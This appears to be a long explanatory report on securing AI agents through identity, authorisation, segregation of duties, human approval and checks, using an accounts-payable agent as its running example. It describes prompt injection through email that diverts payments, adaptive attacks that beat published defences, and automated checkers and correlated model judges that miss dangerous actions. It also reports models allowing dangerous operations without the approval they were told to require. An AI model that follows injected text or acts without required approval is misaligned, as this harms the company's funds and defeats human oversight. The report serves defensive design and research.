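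The decision point can use facts that nobody knew when the manager set up the agent. It can check whether the order is still open, whether another copy of the agent paid the same invoice at 10:11, and whether the recipient is on the company's list of verified accounts. These checks need no language model, so an attacker can't get round them with persuasive text. In the filings summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all called for at least one such fixed layer outside the model.

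If every check passes, the gateway forwards the payment and records the decision in a log that the agent can't change. This design works only if the agent has no other route to the payment service. The OpenID group describes such a gap in connections that use the Model Context Protocol. A connection can begin as ordinary web traffic, which a gateway can inspect, and then switch to a streaming protocol called WebSocket. Inspection tools designed for web traffic miss the messages sent after the switch, so checking only the start of the connection isn't enough.

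The manufacturer must also decide what the gateway does when the decision point is unavailable. Refusing every request delays payments to suppliers, while relying on earlier decisions gives an attacker a reason to disable the decision point. The OpenID group wants systems to refuse whenever they can't verify who issued a credential, and warns against silently falling back on stored keys.

### When an early "allow" goes stale

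Designers often store authorisation decisions because each new check takes time and can fail. The customer support system in the Five Eyes agencies' scenario relied on decisions stored at start-up, which let an attacker who had taken over its scheduling component use sensitive account functions.

Checking permission again at each request would not be enough to stop this attack. If the policy still gave the agent broad access, the decision point would return the same answer in the afternoon as it had at start-up. A new check helps only if it uses information that has changed or that the first check did not use. Here, it could use the fact that the request came from the scheduling component, which has no reason to change accounts, or that the customer has no open ticket. The organisation would first have to give the component its own identity and make the ticket records available to the decision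 point.

Permissions go stale faster with agents than in ordinary software because agents revise their plans as they work. The accounts-payable agent might get permission to search old emails for a missing order number, find it in the first message, and move on to the next invoice with the permission still active. If the permission applied only to one invoice, the decision point could refuse further searches.

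Booth and colleagues raise a harder case, in which an agent gets access to new tools and combines data from several sources. A user may be allowed to see each source but not what they reveal together. For example, an employee might be allowed to see the prices on individual orders, but the full set would reveal the company's bargaining position with every supplier. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone could tell how sensitive such a combination is. A decision point that considers each request separately can't, because it would need a history of what the agent has already read and a rule about which combinations matter.

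### Passing permissions down a chain

Suppose the manufacturer splits the work between one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them. The reading agent could forward its token with the request, but the paying agent would then also have access to the mailbox. If the paying agent used only its own token, the payment service would have no record that the request began with the finance manager's instruction.

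Transaction tokens are a proposed standard for this problem. When a task enters the company's systems, a central service creates a signed token that records who started the task and what it concerns. The token then travels with the request from one program to the next, while each program also proves its own identity. The aim is for authority to shrink as programs pass it on. If Pₖ is the set of permissions available at step k of the chain, the rule is

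Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ Pₖ

so no step can have more authority than the one before it. Without such a rule, permissions can accumulate. The OpenID Foundation group gives the example of one agent with access to email and another with access to financial systems, where an attacker able to impersonate both can reach everything.

Transaction tokens were not yet in wide use in March 2026, according to the group, and Fisher and Galluzzo still described them in August as work in progress. Within the manufacturer, every program can trust a single service to issue the tokens, but when a supplier's agent contacts the manufacturer's, each company needs a way to decide whose credentials to accept. The OpenID group proposes a "trust fabric", in which recognised authorities publish signed information about who may issue credentials and for what, and suggests OpenID Federation as one way to build it. The foundation has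 an interest in recommending that standard because it develops it, but the problem is real, and lists of trusted partners maintained by hand would soon be out of date.

### The unfinished work at NIST

NIST has recommended identity standards for agents while still working out how to apply them. Booth and colleagues wrote their February paper to plan a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence that would build example systems from commercial products and publish the details. The project would cover agents inside companies, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software, but not agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. They ask readers how to apply zero trust to agents, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to connect that action to a human's approval.

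The February paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post drew on those responses, and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed on 27 October. Respondents to CAISI's separate request agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a foundation but are incomplete for agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary.

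The US government also has no unified system for establishing its AI agents' identities across agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The German and French cyber security agencies, BSI and ANSSI, applied zero trust more broadly in their 2025 design principles for systems built on language models. Besides authentication and authorisation, the principles cover isolation, monitoring, and restrictions on inputs and outputs. The broader approach suits agents because a company can know exactly which agent is making a request and still have good reason to distrust the request.

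### A valid request from a hijacked agent

Suppose an attacker has hijacked the accounts-payable agent with instructions hidden in an email. Nobody has changed the agent's code, so it receives its identity document as usual. It signs with its own key and presents a token that correctly names the finance manager. If the payment is below 5,000 euros and the policy doesn't restrict the recipient, the decision point allows it.

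A narrower token doesn't necessarily help, because the agent supplies the details when it asks for the token. A hijacked agent would request a token to pay 3,200 euros to the attacker's account, and the payment service would then confirm that the payment matched the token.

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity systems being built for agents can establish who is making a request but not whether to allow it. This objection applies to systems that check only identity. A policy decision point also decides whether to allow the request, based on permissions and circumstances, though it may have no information about the agent's purpose. A check on the recipient would block the attacker's payment even without that information.

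The agent could declare its purpose so that the decision takes it into account, and Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. But the declaration would come from the model the attacker has hijacked, and that model could describe the payment as payment of a supplier's invoice. Recording the manager's instruction before the agent reads anything from outside, for instance in a transaction token, would be safer. The decision point could then compare later requests with that instruction. In this case the comparison would help little, because the manager's standing instruction to pay matching invoices names neither a supplier nor an account.

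Identity checks can still help against hijacking despite these limits. In the procurement scenario from the Five Eyes agencies, an attacker compromises a minor tool and inherits the agent's privileges over contracts and payments. If each token worked with only one service, the attacker could not do this, because the tool would have no token that the payment system accepts. The attacker would instead have to mislead the agent through the tool's output, which is harder to do reliably and gives the company a chance to block the resulting request.

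### What a log entry can prove

The OpenID Foundation group lists what a system should record when agents use short-lived permissions. For the 10:14 payment, the record might look like this:

| Item | Record for the payment |
|---|---|
| Who issued the token | The manufacturer's authorisation server |
| Which agent received it | The payment agent, copy 7 |
| For whom the agent acted | The finance manager |
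| What the token allowed, and where | One payment of 3,200 euros to a stated account, through the payment service |
| When it was valid | 10:14 to 10:19 |
| How the permission was narrowed | From any payment up to 5,000 euros to this one |
| Final decision | Allowed |

With sound signatures, this is strong evidence about who acted and for whom. It supports non-repudiation, which means that a party can't later plausibly deny its part in a transaction. But the signature proves only that someone used the agent's key. An investigator also has to rule out that the key was stolen. Ruling this out is easier if the key was kept in protected hardware.

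A false invoice from the bearings supplier's hacked email account would produce the same record, apart from the account number and perhaps the time. To discover the fraud, an investigator would need the manager's instruction, the email, the purchase order and the sequence of tool calls. The Five Eyes agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. From those details, the investigator could see that the account number came from the email and that the agent never compared it with anything else.

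Even a complete record of what the agent read doesn't prove which part of it led to the payment. If the model wrote an explanation, it may be plausible without accurately describing how the model arrived at its output. The investigator can't settle the matter by running the agent again either, because agents may act differently even when the prompts appear identical, as the agencies note. A hundred repetitions could give an estimate of how often the false invoice leads to a payment, but they wouldn't show why it did that morning.

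A log is also worthless as evidence if somebody can rewrite it. Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof. One long-established method links the entries with hashes. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, the system stores

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

with each entry. Anyone who changes an old entry changes its hash, and therefore every hash after it. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. This protects a record from later changes but does not make its contents true. If the agent reported that it had checked a bank account when it hadn't, the chain would preserve the false report.

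The agencies warn that agents' logs can become so large and repetitive that people struggle to find anything useful in them. When several agents share a task, each may record only part of what happened, and some tools act where the company does not monitor. Detailed logs can also create a security risk, because they may contain tokens that a thief could use.

The record of the 10:14 payment names the finance manager, who never saw the invoice. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for such records to distinguish clearly between what a human intended and what an agent did. The log can prove that the manager authorised the agent to pay invoices, but not that the manager meant it to pay this one. If the invoice were false, the log wouldn't determine whether the manager, the agent's vendor or the employee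 who wrote the payment policy should answer for the loss. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to assign legal accountability in their policies, and the manufacturer would need to do so before the first disputed payment.

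## Segregation of duties and human approval

The agent that made the 10:14 payment had also read the invoice and matched it to an order. A careful company would divide that work between at least two clerks. This is called segregation of duties, or separation of duties in some documents.

### Why a second person helps

Among people, segregation of duties depends on the two parties having separate interests and information. A clerk who invents a supplier gains from the false payment, while the colleague who must approve it gains nothing and could lose their job over it. Fraud therefore requires the two to conspire, as Clark and Wilson pointed out.

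A second person with separate information can also catch honest mistakes. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, whoever records the arrival of the goods has seen them, so an invoice for goods that never came conflicts with a record that the invoice's author doesn't control. *Commercial Security*, a short account of their ideas, adds that a company can count its stock and compare the total with its ledgers. The company loses much of this benefit if the second person only rereads the first person's paperwork.

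According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the median loss from frauds by three or more people was almost six times the median loss from frauds by one person. This fits the idea that dividing duties limits what one person can steal, though large schemes may also need more people.

### Roles for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give agents roles with clear boundaries, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", presumably for planning, collecting information and making changes. Actions with moderate stakes should require several agents to agree, and those with high stakes should also require human approval. When agents pass permissions on, the system should set an expiry time and record who granted what.

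All of this depends on the agencies' ban on agents changing their own permissions, because an Actuator that could give itself the Reader's access would undo the split. *L3M* (2026) describes a system with such a ban built in, where an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. In one arrangement, an agent builds a program but can't run it, and another agent runs the program but can't change it.

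Agents can get round a ban on self-approval if they can approve one another. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) takes this point from an industry analysis. Suppose the accounts-payable agent could create a helper and ask it for approval. The log would show two agents, but one would have written the other's instructions. The company must therefore decide in advance who approves which request, and prevent the agents from changing that decision.

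### Splitting the accounts-payable agent

The manufacturer could divide its agent into three, each with its own identity:

| Agent | What it can use | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | The invoice mailbox | Supplier, order number, amount and account number |
| Matching agent | Purchase orders and supplier records, without changing them | A signed approval or a refusal |
| Paying agent | The payment tool | A payment request with the approval attached |

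The payment service should refuse any request that lacks the matching agent's approval. An attacker who hijacked the reading agent could then make it report false invoice details, but could not make it pay anyone or look up the company's prices.

None of the three agents can change supplier records. Anyone who can change a supplier's bank details can redirect every later payment without touching an invoice, so whoever makes payments should not have that access.

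Splitting the work among three agents does not by itself stop the false invoice sent from the bearings supplier's hacked email account. If the matching agent compares only the order number, goods and price, all three agents do their work correctly and the fraudster gets 3,200 euros. If it also compares the invoice's account number with the supplier record, it finds the mismatch, because the record is a second source of information. A single agent with access to the record could make the same comparison, but an attacker who hijacked that agent could make it skip the step.

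### When two checkers miss the same payment

The agencies' advice on moderate stakes goes further than dividing the work, since it relies on several agents reaching the same verdict. How much a second verdict adds depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. If each of two checkers misses a bad payment with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is

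p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the result for checkers whose errors are unrelated. The second term adds the misses they share because their errors are related. At r = 1 the formula reduces to p, so the second checker catches nothing that the first one misses.

Suppose two checkers each miss 5 percent of bad payments. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss about 3.1 percent, so the second checker catches only about 38 percent of the bad payments the first one misses.

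### How often language models err together

The best-known evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33 percent for random guesses, and 42 percent of the time on the second, against about 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

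These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, whereas r measures whether they err on the same questions. An agent that approves or refuses a payment can be wrong about it in only one way, so r is the relevant measure here.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same errors when judging which of two responses is better, using pairs with a known preferred answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 general pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. On 300 pairs about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

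Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a lower correlation, 0.39, among nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. To express how many independent judges a panel of k is worth, Kohli used the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

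which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. As k grows, the value approaches 1/r, so no number of extra judges with this correlation would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. For independent judges of the same accuracy, the figure would have been 99.99 percent.

The table applies the measured correlations to checkers that each miss 5 percent of bad payments.

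| Pair of checkers | r | Bad payments that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 2.5 |
| An average pair from Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 21 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, general pairs | 0.56 | 29 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, safety pairs | 0.60 | 31 |
| Always wrong together | 1 | 50 |

These experiments did not test invoice checking, so the correlation for payments could be higher or lower. People also disagree about many of Kohli's items. But difficult questions explain little of the correlation in either study. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models on the general pairs hardly changed.

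The experiments also had no attacker. A fraudster can test invoices on a public model and send only the ones it approves, which other models would then be more likely to approve too. The correlation on deliberately misleading invoices may therefore be higher than on ordinary mistakes.

### Choosing a different second checker

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends auditing which agents share a base model, training data or prompt style, and diversifying them, especially where one model verifies another's work. Buying a model from a second company may not be enough. In the test by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, the correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42 on general pairs, about the same as among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small models with published weights was only 0.07.

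A small model makes many more errors, but it can still be the better second checker. For checkers with different miss rates, the formula becomes

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

On the general pairs, GPT, Claude and Grok erred about 8 percent of the time and the small models about 34 percent. Two leading models would both err on about 4.8 percent of pairs, while a leading model and a small one would both err on about 3.6 percent. But if the manufacturer required approval from both a leading model and a small one, the small model would refuse many genuine invoices, and somebody would have to deal with them.

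Choosing a different model for the second check does not help when the evidence contains no sign of a problem. A second model, even one from another developer, will probably approve the payment too if it sees only the false invoice and the purchase order, like a clerk who only rereads a colleague's paperwork.

Agents also don't have separate interests, as two clerks do. They can't be bribed, but a checking agent doesn't risk losing its job for approving a bad action, and a hijacked agent can send it a persuasive explanation. A designer can reduce this danger by controlling what the checker reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that sees only the user's messages and a coding agent's tool calls, then decides whether to allow the agent's actions. The engineers removed the agent's prose so that it could not influence the checker's decision, and removed tool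 results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

The same checker examines work that one agent delegates to another. The first agent's instruction looks to the receiving agent like a user's request, and so seems fully authorised. The checker therefore compares the instruction with the real user's messages before the handover.

### What the split still protects

Dividing permissions between agents works even if they all share the same weaknesses, because it doesn't depend on judgement. An agent that reads email but has no payment tool can't make a payment, even if it badly misreads a message.

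Jing tested a division of this kind on agents that run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a gate with fixed rules allows or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3 percent with direct execution to 7.7 percent with the full system. Much of the protection came from a sandbox, a restricted area of the operating system in which the action runs. Without it, 30.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The full system also refused 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks. Jing did not test agents that collude.

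Tests of an early version showed that the gate approved a description of an action, and the agent could then swap the file before the executor ran it. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and letting the executor use each approval only once. The manufacturer's approvals should likewise specify the invoice, the amount and the account, and expire once the payment is made. Otherwise the paying agent could reuse an approval for another supplier.

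*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) applies a similar idea to treasury, lending and other financial work. The model only proposes a financial action, and a separate control decides whether the action is authorized. This approach covers only checks that a company can write down as rules, so someone else must judge matters such as whether an odd invoice is genuine.

### Which actions need a person

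The Five Eyes agencies want a human to approve actions when an error would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and Jing's results support not leaving that decision to the agent. Jing instructed three commercial models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then gave them 150 cases five times each. The models allowed 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed every dangerous operation.

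The manufacturer sends invoices above 5,000 euros to an employee. This rule is easy to enforce, but a fraudster can avoid it by sending two invoices for 4,900 euros each. It would be harder to avoid a rule that a person must approve the first payment to any new account, whatever the amount. Suppliers rarely change banks, so the employee would also see few requests.

### How people answer permission prompts

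People stop reading approval requests when they get too many. In NIST's August post, Fisher and Galluzzo call this consent fatigue and compare it with a known attack on logins, in which an attacker who has stolen a password sends the victim one confirmation request after another until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can lead its user to do the same without any attacker, and the company's record of human approval is then very weak evidence that anyone reviewed the requests.

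*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most of those requests were probably safe. To measure how carefully users review prompts, researchers have to include requests that a careful person would refuse.

Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing a product meant to replace these prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a finance employee handling an employer's money. These caveats do not explain the decline within sessions as easily.

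Reviewers also seem to become less strict over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

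Reviewers can miss problems even when they are paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents at work. They kept testing and checking the agents' work, but missed hidden defects because their checks did not turn up the evidence needed to find them. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to find it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent on manipulative websites avoided more of the traps, but their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen.

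Approval prompts often leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows the problem.

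Eighty people each decided whether to approve twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Approvals fell to 32.5 percent when the prompt included the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. They fell to 24.2 percent when it also connected the relevant steps in one statement, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. With the fuller prompt, approvals of safe requests also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 percent, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, an increase that an employee who approves two hundred payments a day would notice.

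### Fewer prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that trying to reduce consent fatigue by asking users less often, for example by letting them set rules in advance, can backfire. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

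The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people with rules approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among those who reviewed each action individually. People with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, but Yan compared whole designs and can't isolate the cause. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have welcomed them.

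The result is stronger evidence against letting users postpone decisions than against showing them fewer prompts. The manufacturer can settle most cases with firm rules, such as never paying an unknown account without calling the supplier, and leave only the exceptions to its employee.

### Approving a whole plan

Another response is to have people approve a plan once instead of approving each step. Fisher and Galluzzo mention "flight plans" of this kind, and Anthropic reports that its users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more harm, because they may reject a plan when they dislike its approach rather than because it is dangerous.

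An agent may have to change its plan when it reads something new, so approving the plan protects the company only if software holds the agent to it and sends any change back to a person. Payments suit this method better than most work, because the accounts-payable agent could prepare a list each afternoon and pay nothing until the employee has approved it. The list would show every supplier, amount and account, with changed accounts at the top.

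### Automated checkers

A third response is to let software answer the approval prompts. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It did less well in the company's earlier evaluation, where it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly inferred permission from something the user had said. For example, it treated a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history.

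*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) lists unclear authorisation as one of three sources of such errors, along with poor judgement and missing information about what an action would affect. The finance manager's one-sentence instruction would be similarly unclear to a checker.

Adding human review to the checker stopped few additional dangerous commands in the experiment. The checker let 116 of 1,053 through, and the testers caught only 6 of those. The problem was that the testers caught too little, not that they shared the checker's blind spots, since the correlation between their errors and the checker's works out at only about 0.09. An independent second checker is useful only if it catches a reasonable share of the first one's errors.

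A person can also overrule a correct warning. In one group in Yan's study, an automated checker handled routine actions and referred the rest to the user. The checker referred all seven excessive actions, but users approved 46 percent of those requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If the approval prompt for the false invoice only asks whether to pay the bearings supplier 3,200 euros, the employee has no reason to refuse. The employee needs to see that the account number came from that morning's email and differs from the one in the supplier record. Ordinary software can find both facts, so the manufacturer may as well block the payment automatically and have the employee phone the supplier instead.

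## Prompt injection: permitted actions that serve an attacker

When the accounts-payable agent pays a false invoice, it uses its own permission to send money where somebody else wants it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the idea with a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

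Engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

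Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and could not specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because SYSX held other sensitive files and would later hold more. Tymshare tried a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user would then have to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they already had one.

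The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but it became dangerous when engineers later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. A company creates much the same risk when it adds a payment tool to an agent that previously only summarised email.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the agent in their procurement scenario a confused deputy because the attacker's carefully worded requests lead it to use privileges that an ordinary user lacks. In this scenario, unlike Hardy's, other agents also rely on the deputy's output and trust its actions, so one confused agent can mislead others that the attacker never contacted.

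### Instructions and data in one stream

Tymshare's user could mislead the compiler only through a file name, but anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to mislead it about any of its tools. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why by comparing prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the NCSC.

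SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly built website puts whatever a visitor types into a form directly into its queries, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL may get the database to run it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the database a command containing a placeholder and send the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed when the text arrives, so the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

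Language models don't enforce a separation between instructions and data. They receive everything as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), from which they predict the next token. Developers can mark an email as data or train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions. Both methods make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the email, but neither makes it impossible. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

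This argument shows that nobody can guarantee a model's resistance to prompt injection in the way that a parameterised query guarantees a database's resistance to SQL injection, but only tests can establish how often attacks succeed.

### One bad payment and three controls

Suppose an attacker poses as someone in the manufacturer's accounts department and emails the invoice mailbox, saying that all payments to the bearings supplier must now go to a new account. A few messages later, the agent reads the supplier's genuine invoice for 3,200 euros and pays it to the new account.

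Least privilege does not prevent this, because the agent needs permission to make payments of this size. Zero trust does not prevent it either, since the request comes from the right agent, with a valid token, on behalf of the right manager. Segregation of duties might require a second agent to approve the payment. But if that agent checks the payment by reading the same emails, it also reads the attacker's notice and may approve the payment, because language models often make the same mistakes.

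Any of the three controls could include a list of verified accounts, which would block the payment. But none of them, as usually stated, requires checking where a value came from.

### How well models resist

The usual test of resistance to prompt injection is the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across four settings: office work, banking, travel and Slack. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 test cases. In each one, the agent works on the task while a tool returns material containing a planted attack. Researchers report how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks achieve their goal.

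Fixed test attacks go out of date because developers can train on them and real attackers can write new ones. Early US government work on this problem includes a January 2025 post by CAISI's technical staff on strengthening tests of agent hijacking.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that how strong a defence appears depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. The study designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. Against most of the defences, more than 90 percent of attacks succeeded.

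No type of defence held up well. Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking text from outside and the other by repeating the user's request after it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained by its developers to resist injection, the success rate was 2 percent for fixed attacks and 96 percent for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the four separate models that screen text for attacks, and 71 percent of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

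The attackers had a lot of computing power and often received detailed feedback, such as a detector's confidence score, but a fraudster may have neither. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. More broadly, they argue that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove the defence is sound.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another contest, which measured attacks on the models themselves. The researchers worked with AI companies and with the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates from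 0.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Participants could see the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, so most real attackers would probably do worse.

The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that the participants were not running out of ideas. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

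1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 39 percent chance of success, and emails cost almost nothing.

The formula can exaggerate the danger, because repeated attempts never succeed against some targets. VentureBeat reported figures from the developer's February 2026 safety report, or system card, for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 86 percent by the tenth, but it was only 78.6 percent by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts.

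Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 percent of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13 percent robust against indirect injection, the relevant measure for an agent that reads email from other people (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model scored higher, 99.99 percent, against direct attacks on its ranking of instructions.

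Progress has been uneven, or at least hard to measure. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both could be true, since a model may improve on one test and get worse on another. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security vendor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

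The best models of late 2026 thus resist most known attacks, and a company choosing a model for an agent should give weight to how well each one resists them. But the manufacturer's agent reads email from anyone who has its address and can pay out up to 5,000 euros before a person checks, so even a very low failure rate would give attackers a reason to keep trying.

### Lowering the agent's privileges

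David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier may send the manufacturer a bill but may not make the manufacturer pay it, so the agent would lose its payment tool after reading the supplier's email.

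Another rule of thumb warns against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who hides instructions in the untrusted content still needs the other two to steal data, so removing any of the three prevents the theft. Meta's "rule of two" is more useful for payments, where the attacker may want money rather than data, because it also covers the ability to change things.

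Such rules are easy to understand and need no new technology, but they would also rule out the accounts-payable agent if applied strictly. This is because they treat everything the agent does after reading an email as suspect, including its use of the company's own purchase orders. A more precise method would restrict only the values that came from the email.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

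The more precise method is information-flow control. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes it as labelling data by its origin and refusing it at sensitive points. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one language model for planning and another for reading.

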